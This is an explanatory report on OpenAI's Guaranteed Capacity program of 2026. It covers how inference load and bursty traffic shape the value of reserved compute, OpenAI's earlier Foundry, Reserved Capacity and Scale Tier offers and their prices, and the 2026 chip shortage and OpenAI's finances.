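# OpenAI Guaranteed Capacity: selling compute access on one-to-three-year commitments

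## What a customer buys when it reserves AI capacity

On 19 May 2026, OpenAI launched Guaranteed Capacity, a program that gives business customers assured access to its models for one, two or three years (Quartz, 2026). Customers commit to a level of annual spending, and those who commit to spend more get a larger discount.

Businesses normally use OpenAI's models through an API, which lets their own software send requests to the models. By default they pay as they go, at list price and with no commitment, and OpenAI reserves no capacity for them. This works well when there is enough compute (the chips, data centres and power that run the models) for everyone who wants it at a given moment, but compute sometimes runs short, which is the only reason assured access is worth paying for.

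### How a request becomes work for a chip

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Ramani and Tantawi (2026), in *An Approximate Queueing Model of LLM Inference Serving for SLO-Driven Autoscaling*, describe how a server handles a request. Software first splits the prompt into tokens, which takes negligible computing. The chip then processes all the input tokens together and stores an intermediate result for each one. It writes the reply one token at a time, reading back the stored results for all earlier tokens each time. Processing the prompt mostly strains the chip's capacity for arithmetic, while writing the reply mostly strains its memory, because each new token requires little calculation but a lot of reading from memory.

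A server runs these steps for many requests at once. At every step it has to load the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) from memory, and one load serves the whole batch. Ramani and Tantawi put the time for one step at $T = \alpha + X\delta$, where $\alpha$ is a fixed overhead, $X$ is the number of active requests and $\delta$ is the average work that each request adds. A busy chip costs less per token because many requests share $\alpha$. But each additional request also lengthens the step, which delays the next token for all the others.

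They also give a formula for the total work in a request with $n$ input tokens and $m$ output tokens. When the chip reads the prompt in a single pass, it comes to

$$W = \beta(n+m) + \gamma\left(n + m\left(n + \frac{m+1}{2}\right)\right)$$

where $\beta$ is the computing time per token and $\gamma$ is the time to access one stored token. Take two requests of 4,500 tokens each, one with 4,000 tokens in and 500 out, the other the reverse. The computing term is the same for both. The memory term is about 2.1 million $\gamma$ for the first and 10 million $\gamma$ for the second, nearly five times as much, and the second request also stays on the chip for 4,000 writing steps instead of 500.

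So a provider can learn little about its load from the number of requests. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) studies a year of traffic on a commercial platform that hosts models such as DeepSeek and Kimi. The platform handled 6.12 billion requests, with 35.8 trillion input tokens and 2.5 trillion output tokens. The average request had about 5,850 input tokens and 410 output tokens, but individual prompts ranged from roughly a hundred tokens to a hundred thousand. For one popular model, the request rate stayed roughly level over two months, while the number of running copies fell in line with the number of tokens.

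Charging by the token, with separate prices for input and output, ties the bill more closely to the computing work done. In December 2026, OpenAI's *Compare models* listed the company's most capable model at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Input already stored from an earlier request cost $0.40 per million tokens, since the chip can skip most of the processing. At the full prices, the average request on Nixon and colleagues' platform would cost a little over six cents, about three quarters of it for input.

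The price also depends on how soon the customer needs the output. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Pricing* listed the newest models at half the standard rate for batch jobs, which can wait, and at double the standard rate for Fast mode, a faster service. A token from the same model could therefore cost four times as much in Fast mode as in a batch job.

AI capacity is usually measured in tokens per minute. A monthly token count doesn't show how fast a customer used the tokens, and that matters because higher speeds tie up more chips and idle chip time can't be saved for later. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI will now let your company pay to ensure 'guaranteed capacity'*, companies could ask for upwards of a billion tokens per minute under the new program, 25 times the highest standard limit that OpenAI listed in December. Tokens per minute is a rough unit because input and output tokens differ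 so much. OpenAI's *Scale Tier for API Customers* sells input and output tokens per minute separately, and a newer product, Reserved Tier, instead measures capacity in dollars of list-price use per minute.

### Why average use understates the need

A customer that averages 1 million tokens per minute uses 43.2 billion tokens over a 30-day month, however much its traffic varies from minute to minute. If its busiest minute reaches 5 million tokens, a reservation of 1 million tokens per minute would leave four fifths of that minute's traffic uncovered. Reserving 5 million would cover all of it, but the customer's utilisation (the share of the purchased capacity that it uses) would average 20%.

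The ratio of five is invented but plausible. *JS$^2$* (2026) gives figures for two recordings of real traffic. In about an hour of requests to Microsoft's Azure cloud, the average minute brought 152 requests and the busiest brought 632, or 4.2 times as many. Two hours of traffic to Alibaba's Qwen models were much smoother, with an average of 359 requests a minute and a peak of 488. *Hierarchical Prediction-based Management for LMaaS Systems* (2025) reports token rates for a week of traffic to an Azure coding service. The peak rate of prompt tokens was 3.3 times the average and 35.6 times the minimum. These rates are half-hour averages, so the rate in the busiest minute was presumably higher.

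All of these figures pool many customers, and a single customer's demand may look quite different. *ServeGen* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced most of the bursts at Alibaba's cloud service to a few of the largest clients, while most clients' traffic was stable and predictable. A steady client might get by with a reservation not far above its average, while a bursty one may need more than five times its average.

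A customer can stay within its allowance for the minute and still send more in two seconds than the server can start processing. *TokenScale* (Lai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) considered a hypothetical system with three times the capacity needed for its running one-minute average, and found that about a quarter of the requests in one real trace still exceeded that capacity. In an Azure trace, the bursts lasted 2.3 seconds on average. *FineServe* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured bursts differently, on a global marketplace for models, and found that the busiest 5% of seconds carried about 9.5% to 18% of an hour's requests, depending on the type of model.

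A provider with many customers can own fewer chips than it would need if they all peaked at once, as long as their peaks fall at different times. Pay-as-you-go service relies on this pooling. Zhang and colleagues saw no strong daily cycle in request volume on their marketplace, which they attributed to its global reach. But pooling is limited when customers' peaks coincide. Xiang and colleagues found that load at Alibaba peaked in the afternoon and dropped sharply in the early morning, and Nixon and colleagues found weekday peaks. A reservation reduces the capacity a provider can pool, because the provider must be able to deliver the reserved capacity whenever the customer calls on it. The provider therefore charges for that capacity even when the customer leaves it idle.

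### What happens when demand exceeds supply

Customers usually run into a rate limit first, which caps how much they can send in a given time. OpenAI limits both requests and tokens per minute, among other measures, and whichever limit the customer reaches first applies. In December 2026 its three paid tiers allowed 1 million, 4 million and 40 million tokens per minute on its most capable model, and customers moved up a tier by buying more credit. On the middle tier, the imaginary customer is well under the limit on average but exceeds it at its peak. The API then refuses its requests with a 429 error, and its software has to wait before trying again. Resending immediately does not help, because failed requests also count towards the limit.

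OpenAI also restricts how quickly traffic may grow. Once a customer reaches 1 million input tokens per minute, the company's rule of thumb is to increase traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. Going from 1 million to 5 million takes four such increases, or about an hour. If a customer's traffic jumps fivefold in one minute, OpenAI may therefore refuse some requests, even if the customer is on the top tier and most of its limit is unused.

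A different error, 503, means that the model is overloaded. A customer can get this error while under its own limit, because a limit of 40 million tokens per minute is permission to send that much and does not oblige OpenAI to have the chips free. By contrast, OpenAI's *Reserved Tier for API Customers* describes reserved capacity as an addition to the customer's rate limits that remains available during peak demand.

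When an overloaded service doesn't refuse requests, it answers them more slowly. On Nixon and colleagues' platform, once a server passed a certain load, the slowest tenth of requests waited much longer for their first token, especially those with long prompts. The time to write the rest of the reply depended mainly on its length and hardly at all on how busy the server was, although Ramani and Tantawi's formula implies that writing should slow down under load too. A user would have noticed the overload mostly as a pause before the reply began.

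Adding servers as demand rises works much better for gradual increases than for spikes. According to Lai and colleagues, starting a new copy of a model takes 3 to 10 seconds when a spare chip is available, which is longer than the average Azure burst. The alternative is to have servers already running before demand rises. Ramani and Tantawi compared two automatic controllers under the same rising load. The one designed to meet speed targets missed them in 7 of 127 checks. The other, which did not take speed into account, ran fewer servers and missed the targets in 27 of 128. Replying quickly under uneven demand therefore requires paying for some idle hardware.

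### Discount, reservation and dedicated hardware

Buyers and sellers use "reserved" loosely, and it can mean three different purchases. A discount for promised spending changes only the price. A reservation means the provider holds capacity for the customer. Dedicated hardware keeps other customers off a particular machine. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sells all three separately, so its rules are a useful precedent.

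The discount is called a Savings Plan. AWS's *Savings Plans FAQs* explain that the customer commits to spend a set number of dollars per hour for one or three years (some plans offer only a one-year term). In return, it pays up to 66% or 72% less for ordinary servers, depending on how flexible the plan is. Use beyond the commitment is charged at the normal On-Demand rate. AWS states that a Savings Plan does not reserve capacity, so the customer may not be able to get servers when they run short.

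On-Demand Capacity Reservations, by contrast, secure capacity but bring no discount. A customer reserves a number of servers of one type in a particular Availability Zone, one of the locations into which AWS divides a region. According to AWS's *Reserve compute capacity with EC2 On-Demand Capacity Reservations*, a reservation that starts immediately has no minimum term and the customer can cancel it at any time, while one for a future date has a commitment period and may carry a cancellation charge. The customer pays the On-Demand rate whether or not it uses the servers. In an example in AWS's *Capacity Reservation pricing and billing*, a customer reserves 20 servers, runs 15, and pays for the 5 idle ones as well. At $0.10 per server per hour, a rate AWS uses in another example, the total is $2 an hour, including 50 cents to keep the idle servers available.

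Customers can combine the two, using a Savings Plan to lower the price of servers they have reserved. AWS also sells zonal Reserved Instances, which provide a discount and hold capacity in return for a one- or three-year commitment. Guaranteed Capacity resembles these, since a single commitment is supposed to bring both a lower price and assured access.

AWS's *Amazon EC2 Dedicated Hosts* describes a physical server dedicated to one customer, which suits buyers who want control over where their software runs or whose software licences are tied to a particular machine. A simpler option, the Dedicated Instance, also keeps other customers off the hardware but doesn't give the buyer that control. Customers can add a Capacity Reservation to Dedicated Instances, which implies that dedicated hardware alone doesn't guarantee that a machine will be available.

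Running an AI model on dedicated chips can cost a customer more than reserving capacity on shared ones. A provider can reserve a set number of tokens per minute on chips shared among many customers, as long as it keeps enough of them free. This is called provisioned throughput: the provider keeps a rate of use available without assigning the customer a particular chip. On a dedicated machine, the customer's requests would not be batched with other customers' requests, so in quiet hours it would bear all the fixed overhead of each processing step.

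### Take-or-pay, drawdown and service levels in one contract

Suppose a company agrees to spend $12 million on a provider's models over one year, at 10% below list price. The provider agrees to keep 5 million tokens per minute available to the company.

Each month's use is subtracted from the $12 million, which is called drawdown. If the company uses $800,000 worth in January, at the discounted price, $11.2 million remains. The rest is easier to use up if the contract also covers a coding tool or office subscriptions than if it covers only a single model. In a statement quoted by TechRadar, OpenAI said Guaranteed Capacity customers can draw down "across the portfolio of OpenAI products".

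The contract is also take-or-pay, which means the buyer pays the agreed minimum even if it uses less. If the company uses only $9 million during the year, it still owes the other $3 million and gets nothing for it. If it uses $14 million, it pays for the extra $2 million on whatever terms the contract sets.

In such a contract, a dollar that the company does not spend in March is still available in April, but unused capacity expires every minute. If the company leaves its 5 million tokens per minute idle at three in the morning, it cannot add them to its capacity for the noon rush.

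A service-level agreement states how well the service must work and what the provider owes if it falls short. Suppose the contract promises 99.9% uptime and a credit of 10% of the month's bill if the service misses that target. In a 30-day month, this allows 43 minutes of downtime, which could all come at the company's peak. If the service misses the target, a company with a $1 million bill for the month gets back $100,000, however much the failure cost its business. OpenAI offers Enterprise customers on Fast mode 99.9% uptime and, for its o3 model, a speed above 80 tokens per second 99% of the time. It measures speed by the median request in each five-minute period, so half of the requests in a period can run slower without a breach.

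## How OpenAI sold reserved capacity from 2023 to early 2026

OpenAI first offered reserved capacity in February 2023, under the name Foundry, without announcing it publicly. On 21 February, developer Travis Fischer posted screenshots of a product brief on Twitter. *OpenAI’s New Foundry Program Offers LLM Clients Dedicated Processing and Fine-Tune Controls* (2023) reported that OpenAI was pitching early access to a few potential clients. OpenAI didn't confirm the plans at the time, and Fischer said the company had deleted the documents from Google Docs, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI leak gives clue to GPT-4 performance*. Foundry's terms are known only from this leak, but a price list OpenAI published later matches it to the dollar.

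### Foundry and dedicated instances

Foundry customers would rent dedicated instances, each a running copy of a model with the computing capacity it needs, reserved for one customer. According to the brief, as summarised in *OpenAI Launches New Developer Program Foundry* (Torres, 2023), customers could monitor their instances with OpenAI's own tools, tune them to their workload, and decide when to move to a newer snapshot (a fixed version of a model). OpenAI promised on-call engineers and 99.5% uptime, which allows 3.6 hours of downtime in a 30-day month.

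Data Center Dynamics reported that a lightweight version of GPT-3.5 cost $26,000 a month on a three-month commitment, or $264,000 for a year. A model the brief called DV, which could take in about 8,000 tokens at once, cost $78,000 a month or $792,000 for a year. The most expensive entry, presumably a second version of DV that could take in 32,000 tokens, cost $156,000 a month. The Decoder guessed that DV was GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. This was probably right, because the later price list includes an 8,000-token GPT-4 at the same price as DV.

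OpenAI publicly offered dedicated instances on 1 March 2023 in *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper*. Developers would pay by the time period for capacity on Microsoft's Azure cloud. They could set the load on their instance, though OpenAI warned that a higher load improves throughput but slows each request. Ramani and Tantawi describe this batching trade-off, and OpenAI makes the choice for everyone on shared chips.

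OpenAI gave no price for an instance in the post, but said dedicated instances could make economic sense above roughly 450 million tokens a day. GPT-3.5 Turbo then cost $0.002 per thousand tokens, so the leaked price of $26,000 a month would have bought about 433 million tokens a day for 30 days. OpenAI didn't name the model behind its threshold, but the two figures are so close that it was probably GPT-3.5 Turbo. On the one-year term, at $22,000 a month, the break-even point falls to about 367 million tokens a day.

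These are large volumes for 2023. Processing 433 million tokens a day means averaging about 300,000 a minute around the clock. A customer whose traffic all came in an eight-hour working day would have had to average about 900,000 a minute in those hours to break even. It is unclear whether one instance could handle that much, since OpenAI didn't publish throughput per instance.

### The Reserved Capacity price list

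OpenAI later sold dedicated instances to Enterprise customers as Reserved Capacity, describing them in wording close to that of the Foundry brief. By November 2026 the product's original web address led to a description of OpenAI's newer Reserved Tier, but a copy of the company's site still has the *Reserved Capacity* page. That page's price list includes GPT-5 but not GPT-5.1. OpenAI's *Changelog* dates those releases to 7 August and 13 November 2025, so the list was probably written between those dates.

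OpenAI charged $260 a month per compute unit on a three-month term and $220 a month on a one-year term, a 15.4% discount. Each instance of a model needed a fixed number of units. GPT-3.5 Turbo needed 100, which comes to $26,000 a month on the three-month term or $264,000 for the one-year term, the same as in the Foundry leak. GPT-4 with an 8,000-token context needed 300, which matches the leaked DV prices. Press reports on Foundry gave only totals, but if the same unit counts applied in 2023, OpenAI kept the unit price unchanged for about two and a half years.

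The one-year term was a good deal only for a customer sure of needing the capacity all year. It cost $2,640 per unit, compared with $3,120 for four three-month terms. A customer that stopped after nine months would have paid only $2,340 for three three-month terms.

OpenAI also set a minimum number of instances, which raised the entry price far more than the discount lowered it. The last two columns below show the listed price per instance multiplied by that minimum.

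| Model | Units per instance | Monthly price per instance, three-month term | Minimum instances | Smallest three-month purchase | Smallest one-year purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100 | $26,000 | 1 | $78,000 | $264,000 |
| GPT-4 (8,000 tokens) | 300 | $78,000 | 2 | $468,000 | $1,584,000 |
| GPT-5 mini | 175 | $45,500 | 3 | $409,500 | $1,386,000 |
| GPT-5 | 270 | $70,200 | 3 | $631,800 | $2,138,400 |
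| GPT-4.1 | 400 | $104,000 | 3 | $936,000 | $3,168,000 |
| o1 | 800 | $208,000 | 3 | $1,872,000 | $6,336,000 |

The heading above the three-month prices per instance has an asterisk, but the surviving copy has no matching footnote, so those prices may have had a condition that is missing from the copy.

A buyer couldn't work out a price per token from this list because it has no throughput figures. An instance of GPT-4o needed 500 units, compared with 300 for GPT-4, even though OpenAI had introduced GPT-4o as its fastest and most affordable flagship model. A GPT-4o instance probably handled many more tokens. To compare an instance with pay-as-you-go, a customer would have needed throughput figures from OpenAI's sales team or from a trial.

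Cuts in the pay-as-you-go price didn't automatically reach these customers either. OpenAI said it based the price of Reserved Capacity on raw compute costs. If it cut the token price because a model had become more efficient, customers that updated to the new version would get more tokens out of the same instances. After any other price cut, their throughput would stay the same, and the reservation would compare less favorably with the pay-as-you-go price.

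### Scale Tier

In April 2024 OpenAI began offering reserved throughput alongside reserved hardware. Customers with steady use of GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo could request provisioned throughput at a discount of 10% to 50%, depending on the size of their commitment, according to OpenAI's *Introducing more enterprise-grade features for API customers* (2024). The announcement didn't specify a minimum size or length for the commitment.

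Scale Tier, which has published prices, probably followed within months. The changelog has no entry for its launch, but GitHub's *feat(api): add service tier argument for chat completions* (2024) shows that on 18 June 2024 one of OpenAI's software libraries added the setting customers use to choose between Scale Tier and shared capacity.

After signing an order form, an Enterprise customer can buy units on its account page. Each unit provides a number of tokens per minute on one model snapshot for at least 30 days. The purchase raises the customer's rate limits by the same amount, and OpenAI promises 99.9% uptime and faster, steadier output than on the pay-as-you-go service. The account page recommends a number of units based on the last 30 days of traffic, as OpenAI's *API Platform* explains. The customer can also cancel units there. The prices shown are standard rates, but some customers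 negotiate discounts in their order forms.

For GPT-5, an input unit of 25,000 tokens per minute cost $75 a day and an output unit of 2,500 tokens per minute cost $60 a day. Suppose a customer sends 100,000 input tokens a minute and receives 7,000 output tokens, about the same ratio as in the average request on Nixon and colleagues' platform. It needs four input units and three output units, which cost $480 a day. If its users start asking for replies twice as long, it needs six output units and pays $660 a day. Until it buys the three extra units, its reserved capacity doesn't cover almost half of its output, and spare input units can't make up the difference.

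OpenAI removed this problem with GPT-5.4, released in March 2026. Input and output tokens now draw on a single allowance, and each output token counts as six tokens because it costs six times as much on the pay-as-you-go service. A unit of 50,000 tokens per minute costs $300 a day. The same customer would use 142,000 tokens per minute by this count, so it would need three units.

At these prices, Scale Tier cost more than pay-as-you-go even if the customer used every token. One GPT-5.4 unit at full use handled 72 million counted tokens a day, so the price was at least $4.17 per million, rising to $8.33 at 50% utilisation. The standard price for input was $2.50 per million, according to Discourse's *Service tiers on Open AI providers* (2026). A customer without a negotiated discount therefore paid at least two thirds more per token in return for speed and reliability. The 2024 offer and Reserved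 Capacity's one-year term, by contrast, lowered the price for larger or longer commitments.

The premium makes it expensive to reserve enough capacity for peaks. If the imaginary customer that averages 1 million tokens a minute and peaks at 5 million used only GPT-5.4 input tokens, its traffic would cost $108,000 a month on the standard service. Covering the peak with Scale Tier would take 100 units, at $900,000 a month. Covering only the average would take 20 units, at $180,000 a month, plus the standard price for any tokens beyond that capacity.

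By default, requests use Scale Tier while the customer has quota left, and the rest run on the shared service. OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ* says these excess requests do not move automatically to the faster pay-as-you-go service that OpenAI also sells. A customer that reserves only enough for its average load therefore depends on the shared service during its busiest minutes, when other customers may well be busiest too.

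Customers can receive a credit if OpenAI misses its promised uptime or speed. For GPT-5.4, the promised speed is more than 50 tokens per second 99% of the time. OpenAI says a customer gets only the larger credit if it misses both promises in the same month.

### Buying speed or a lower price without a commitment

On 27 June 2025, OpenAI launched Priority processing (renamed Fast mode in July 2026), an alternative for customers that mainly wanted speed. Customers mark individual requests as priority and pay more for those requests' tokens, without buying anything in advance. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI's *Priority Processing for API Customers* listed $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, twice the standard rates. Discourse, which makes forum software, described the service as about 1.5 times as fast as standard processing. OpenAI promised enterprise customers the same uptime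 and speed for GPT-5.4 as on Scale Tier.

Scale Tier, at $4.17, is cheaper than Priority, at $5, only if the customer uses more than 83% of its units. The threshold is the same for GPT-5 input and output. Few customers with uneven traffic could keep utilisation that high. The imaginary customer would pay $216,000 a month to send everything through Priority, less than a quarter of the cost of covering its peak with Scale Tier.

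The imaginary customer would give up the extra capacity. Priority requests count towards the same rate limit as standard ones, so paying double doesn't let a customer send more. If its traffic grows too quickly, OpenAI may also move some requests down to standard speed and charge the standard rate for them. A fivefold jump in one minute is the kind of traffic this rule targets, so the customer might lose its priority when it most wanted it. OpenAI's *Fast mode* advises customers who are often downgraded to consider buying Scale Tier.

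By contrast, OpenAI charges half price for Batch and Flex, which are for customers that can wait. It released the Batch API on 15 April 2024. The customer submits a file of requests and gets a file of results within 24 hours, often sooner. OpenAI suggested it for jobs such as classifying or summarising documents. According to OpenAI's *Batch API FAQ*, Batch rate limits are completely separate from the others, so a large overnight job doesn't use up the allowance a company needs for its live traffic. Because OpenAI has a whole day to finish, it can presumably run much of this work on chips that would otherwise be idle.

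Flex, which followed in April 2025, charges Batch rates for requests that customers send individually. AIN's *OpenAI launches Flex Processing to complete slower tasks cheaply* (2025) reported that o3, one of the first two models on Flex, cost $5 per million input tokens instead of $10. Replies are slower, and OpenAI's sample code raises the time limit for a request from 10 to 15 minutes. When resources run short, OpenAI refuses Flex requests and doesn't charge for them. OpenAI's *Flex processing* suggests retrying later or resending the request at the standard price.

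In spring 2026, a customer could pay $1.25, $2.50 or $5 per million GPT-5.4 input tokens, depending on how long it was willing to wait. None of these prices included reserved capacity. As compute became scarce in 2026, a customer that wanted OpenAI to hold capacity for it had to buy Scale Tier or Reserved Capacity.

### Tied to a model, for a year at most

Both reservations tied the customer to particular models. Scale Tier was stricter, because each unit works for only one snapshot. Reserved Capacity customers chose when to update their snapshot and could ask OpenAI's support team to switch them to another model, but switching could change the number of units they needed. The minimum of three GPT-5 instances took 810 units, while three GPT-4.1 instances took 1,200, so a customer moving from GPT-5 to GPT-4.1 would have needed about 48% more units.

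OpenAI could release new models and cut prices during a one-year reservation. A company that reserved GPT-5 for a year on its release day in August 2025 would have seen OpenAI release GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 before the term ended. In April 2025, o3 cost $10 per million input tokens at the standard rate. A year later, OpenAI charged $3.50 for it even at the higher Priority rate.

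The longest term OpenAI listed for Reserved Capacity was one year, which is the shortest term under Guaranteed Capacity. Scale Tier units had a 30-day minimum and renewed until the customer cancelled them, so a company could keep them for more than a year. But OpenAI did not list a term longer than a year that would fix the price or secure the capacity in advance.

Enterprise customers could also commit to a year of spending with OpenAI, which was much less restrictive. Every processing mode counts towards this commitment, so a customer can shift spending between standard, Batch and Fast mode as its needs change. But standard and Fast mode requests still share the ordinary rate limits, and a customer that wants a set number of tokens per minute beyond those limits has to buy it separately.

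## The compute shortage and OpenAI's finances before the launch

By April 2026, OpenAI's one-year limit on reservations looked short compared with contracts for renting the chips themselves. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents AI chips to OpenAI and others, raised its prices by 20% and its minimum contract from one year to three, according to the investor Tunguz. Demand for AI was growing faster than suppliers could add chips, and OpenAI was signing computing contracts that it would need years of growth to pay for.

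### Coding agents and the growth in use

Much of the new demand came from agents, which are models that carry out a task in many steps, using tools and checking their own results. Each step is a separate request that usually includes what the agent has done so far. One instruction from a programmer can therefore set off hundreds of requests, and a programmer can run several agents at once.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had 1.6 million weekly users in late February, more than triple the number at the start of the year, according to OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026). On 31 March OpenAI (2026) put the number above 2 million and said usage was growing by more than 70% a month. Eight days later the number was 3 million, according to *The next phase of enterprise AI* by Denise Dresser (2026), OpenAI's revenue chief. She added that the most advanced users had gone from asking for help with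 tasks to managing teams of agents.

OpenAI's APIs were processing more than 15 billion tokens per minute by the end of March. At that rate, they would take less than two days to process the full year of traffic that Nixon and colleagues studied. A request for a billion tokens per minute under Guaranteed Capacity would equal nearly a fifteenth of OpenAI's API traffic at the end of March.

Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, grew even faster. Its annualised revenue passed $30 billion in early April, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025, according to Kim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by the chip industry research firm SemiAnalysis, describes agents as the most visible source of the new demand for chips. The firm itself used billions of tokens in one week, at about $5,000 per billion, and judged the time saved to be worth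 far more. If other buyers agree, higher prices will do little to reduce demand.

### Limits and outages

Providers responded by limiting use or charging for it more precisely. According to *Claude March 2026 usage promotion* (2026), Anthropic let subscribers use its Claude models twice as much as usual from 13 to 28 March, except between 8 a.m. and 2 p.m. Eastern time on weekdays. Anthropic called this a promotion, but it also gave people a reason to move their work out of the busiest hours, when spare chips are scarcest.

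Flat subscriptions were also a problem, because a customer who runs agents all day pays the same as one who asks a few questions but costs the provider much more. The consulting firm BCG lists several changes within a few weeks. The coding tool Windsurf introduced hard weekly limits in March. In early April, OpenAI began charging for Codex by the token instead of by the message, and GitHub tightened Copilot's limits days later. Anthropic started moving enterprise customers to $20 per seat plus the API price of their tokens. BCG reports that Anthropic explicitly blamed the compute shortage for this change, which makes it better evidence than the promotion.

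Outages are harder to interpret. On 31 March, Anthropic's (2026) status page listed 90-day uptime of 99.04% for its API and 98.89% for its chat service, equivalent to about 21 and 24 hours of downtime. OpenAI promises Scale Tier customers 99.9% uptime, which would allow about two hours over the same period. In an incident on 27 March, error rates took nearly seven hours to return to normal after Anthropic began investigating. Pingoru's *Anthropic Outage History* (2026), a log of the same status page, lists 49 incidents in April, with at least one open for a total of 44 of the month's 720 hours.

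In its notices for March, Anthropic did not attribute any of these failures to a lack of chips, and some plainly had other causes, such as faulty logins or a bug in the desktop app. Kim, who used Claude, and Curry (2026), in *OpenAI Turns AI's Capacity Crunch Into a New Enterprise Offering*, both blamed excess demand, and they may be right about many of the outages. Either way, a business that depended on the API had reason to want firmer promises, although reserved capacity would not protect it from a software bug.

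OpenAI was also short of compute. In remarks that Tunguz quotes, its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company was making "very tough trades" and leaving some projects aside because it lacked compute. The Stack's *OpenAI* reported that the company closed its Sora video generator in March. The closure would have freed chips, whatever the reason for it. Even Google, which owns a large cloud business, had reportedly begun to scrutinise its employees' use of compute, according to Curry.

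### The price of renting a chip

The clearest sign of a shortage is the rental price of Nvidia's H100, an older chip still widely used for AI. SemiAnalysis, which surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers every month, found that the price on a one-year contract rose 38%, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. That is an increase of about $5,700 per chip over a year. Most people in the market had expected the price to fall, because Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips do the same work more cheaply.

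By March, customers sometimes could not get chips even by paying more. Chips for rent without a contract had sold out, and customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September. Some renewed H100 contracts at the price they had agreed two or three years earlier. Cloud companies could ask for larger upfront payments and longer contracts, and choose start dates that suited them. SemiAnalysis also sells price data and helps AI companies find chips, so it gains from interest in the shortage, but other sources also suggest that chips were scarce. TrendForce, which tracks the electronics industry, reports price rises of 5% to 34% for AI chips at Alibaba's cloud business from 18 April, and of 5% at Tencent's from 9 May.

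Prices for the B200, a Blackwell chip, rose faster and less steadily. In mid-April, Tunguz put the rental price of Blackwell chips at $4.08 an hour, up from $2.75 two months earlier. Two weeks later, Tunguz put the B200 spot price at $4.95, up from $2.31 in early March. Both starting prices can be right only if the price fell in late February. Spot prices apply to chips rented for immediate use, a small part of the market, so the H100 contract price is a better guide to what large buyers paid.

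AI developers dominate the market for four- or five-year contracts to rent whole clusters of chips. According to SemiAnalysis, cloud companies like these contracts because they can borrow against them, since lenders can see that the customer's payments will last as long as the loan. But the developer owes fixed payments for years, while its own pay-as-you-go customers can leave at any time.

### Working capacity and contracted capacity

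Companies measure large amounts of compute by the electrical power the data centres can draw, in gigawatts. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, January 2026) lists OpenAI's compute and annualised revenue for three years. The last column below divides one by the other.

| Year | Compute | Annualised revenue | Revenue per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | $2 billion | $10 billion |
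| 2024 | 0.6 GW | $6 billion | $10 billion |
| 2025 | about 1.9 GW | over $20 billion | over $10 billion |

Friar concluded that revenue "directly tracks available compute" and that more compute would have brought in customers faster. The steady ratio fits this claim, but it would look much the same if OpenAI had bought more compute whenever its revenue allowed. Some of the compute also went to research and training, which bring in no money directly.

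OpenAI used the 2025 figure again in an April memo to investors and estimated Anthropic's 2025 capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. It expected Anthropic to reach 7 or 8 gigawatts by the end of 2027 and planned to have 30 gigawatts itself by 2030. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had an incentive to make its lead look large. When reporters asked about the memo, Anthropic pointed to an agreement with Google and Broadcom for about 3.5 gigawatts starting in 2027, according to Quartz (2026).

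OpenAI's revenue of $2 billion a month in March was equivalent to $24 billion a year, less than Anthropic's $30 billion. If the two companies count revenue the same way and OpenAI's estimate was about right, Anthropic was earning more with less compute. That would help explain why Anthropic was so short of compute. It would also weaken Friar's argument by suggesting that revenue depends on what a company sells as well as on how many chips it has.

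On 29 April OpenAI announced that it had already passed its goal of securing 10 gigawatts of computing capacity in the United States by 2029. It had added more than 3 of those gigawatts in the previous 90 days, according to its *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026) reports that the total counts signed contracts. Amazon accounted for 2 gigawatts, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal*. In the same period OpenAI turned down an expansion of its Texas site, paused a project in Britain and dropped one in Norway.

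The research group Epoch AI used satellite images and public filings to check the seven American sites of Stargate, OpenAI's main data-centre project. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) found more than 9 gigawatts planned but only 0.6 in operation in April, all at Abilene, Texas. Abilene was due to gain another 0.6 gigawatts by the autumn. Five other sites, totalling 8.1 gigawatts, were due for completion at the end of 2028, although some of their buildings would open earlier. OpenAI also rented chips elsewhere, including from Microsoft and CoreWeave, so Abilene was only part of its working capacity.

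A one-year commitment signed in May 2026 would end about a year and a half before the five sites were due for completion, so OpenAI would have to serve it mostly from chips already running or about to start. A three-year commitment would last until May 2029, and OpenAI could plan to serve the later years from buildings that in some cases had only foundations in April 2026. Construction delays would then make the commitment harder to keep.

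OpenAI could also try to outbid other users for existing chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only about 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-funded developers together probably used less than half. OpenAI's finances largely determined how much of the rest it could get.

### Funding and the $600 billion plan

On 27 February OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment: $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and the Japanese investment company SoftBank. By the time the round closed on 31 March, other investors had raised the total to $122 billion, at a valuation of $852 billion. Amazon and Nvidia also supply OpenAI with compute, so some of their money would come back to them as payment.

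OpenAI described the $122 billion as "committed capital", but it had not yet received all of it. Amazon would begin with $15 billion and add $35 billion if OpenAI met certain conditions, according to Capacity's *OpenAI secures $110bn funding round led by Amazon, Nvidia & Softbank* (2026). The Stack reported that OpenAI had to list on the stock market or achieve "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most work as well as people) by the end of 2028. The conditional $35 billion was almost 30% of the round.

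Business customers brought in more than 40% of OpenAI's revenue, or over $800 million a month, and OpenAI expected them to bring in as much as consumers by the end of 2026. But Quartz reported that OpenAI's share of US enterprise spending on AI had fallen from 50% to 27%, while Anthropic's had risen to 40%.

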